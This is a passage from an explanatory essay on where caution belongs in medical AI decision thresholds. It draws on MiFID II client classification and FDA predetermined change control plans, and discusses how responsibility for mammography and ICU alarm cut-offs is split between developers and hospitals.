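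These protections restrict what a firm may recommend or sell to each kind of client. None of them requires the firm to give retail clients a gloomier forecast, so one honest forecast can serve both groups. MiFID II also lets an experienced retail client ask to be treated as a professional. The firm must assess the client's expertise and warn them in writing about the protections they will lose, and the client must confirm in a separate document that they understand. A developer could require something similar from a user who wants a threshold outside the normal limits.

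### Responsibility for the threshold

A developer who sets the threshold tests the whole system and can answer for its results. If the hospital sets the threshold instead, the developer and the hospital can each blame the other for a missed illness. Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold does make such disputes easier to settle, because an investigator can compare the estimates with outcomes and the threshold with how harmful the hospital said each kind of error would be. If the model has built-in caution that nobody recorded, a bad result could come from either the estimate or the caution.

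Rules for medical devices place much of the responsibility on the manufacturer. In the United States, changes to a marketed device generally require another submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

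The FDA's previous edition, from December 2024, gives examples of suitable changes, including better measured performance and compatibility with new versions of an imaging machine. A plan can also allow different changes at different sites if it explains which local conditions justify them. A new cut-off after a mammography upgrade seems to fit this description well.

A new cut-off for a hospital where errors have different consequences is harder to fit into an authorised plan for changes. Such a change deliberately increases false alarms to catch more illness, or misses more illness to reduce false alarms. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will ensure that improving one does not make the other unacceptably worse, so the manufacturer would have to specify the acceptable trade-offs in advance. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and departing from an authorised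 plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers were not using the plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

A manufacturer can also build the choice of threshold into the device. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of Transpara that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram when their score exceeded a level set by the user (60 by default). A hospital that stays within an authorised range is presumably using the device as intended, not modifying it. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the model's accuracy across that range, and the hospital for the threshold it chose.

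### When a fixed posture is better

A fixed threshold is better when the model has one user, the costs of error are stable and nobody will reuse the reports. An alarm for unstable patients in a single intensive care unit could meet all three conditions. The staff respond to the alarm and never see a probability, so an adjustable threshold would give them another setting to get wrong. The developer can concentrate its testing on one threshold, but must still repeat the tests when the monitors or the mix of patients changes.

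It is hardest to guarantee that the model won't be reused, because another unit may adopt the alarm years later, or a researcher may want the probabilities behind it. Keeping those probabilities takes little effort. Even for a single user, then, the developer should normally build the caution into a fixed threshold rather than into the estimate. The exception is a model that makes better decisions when trained with the error costs, as some simple linear models do.
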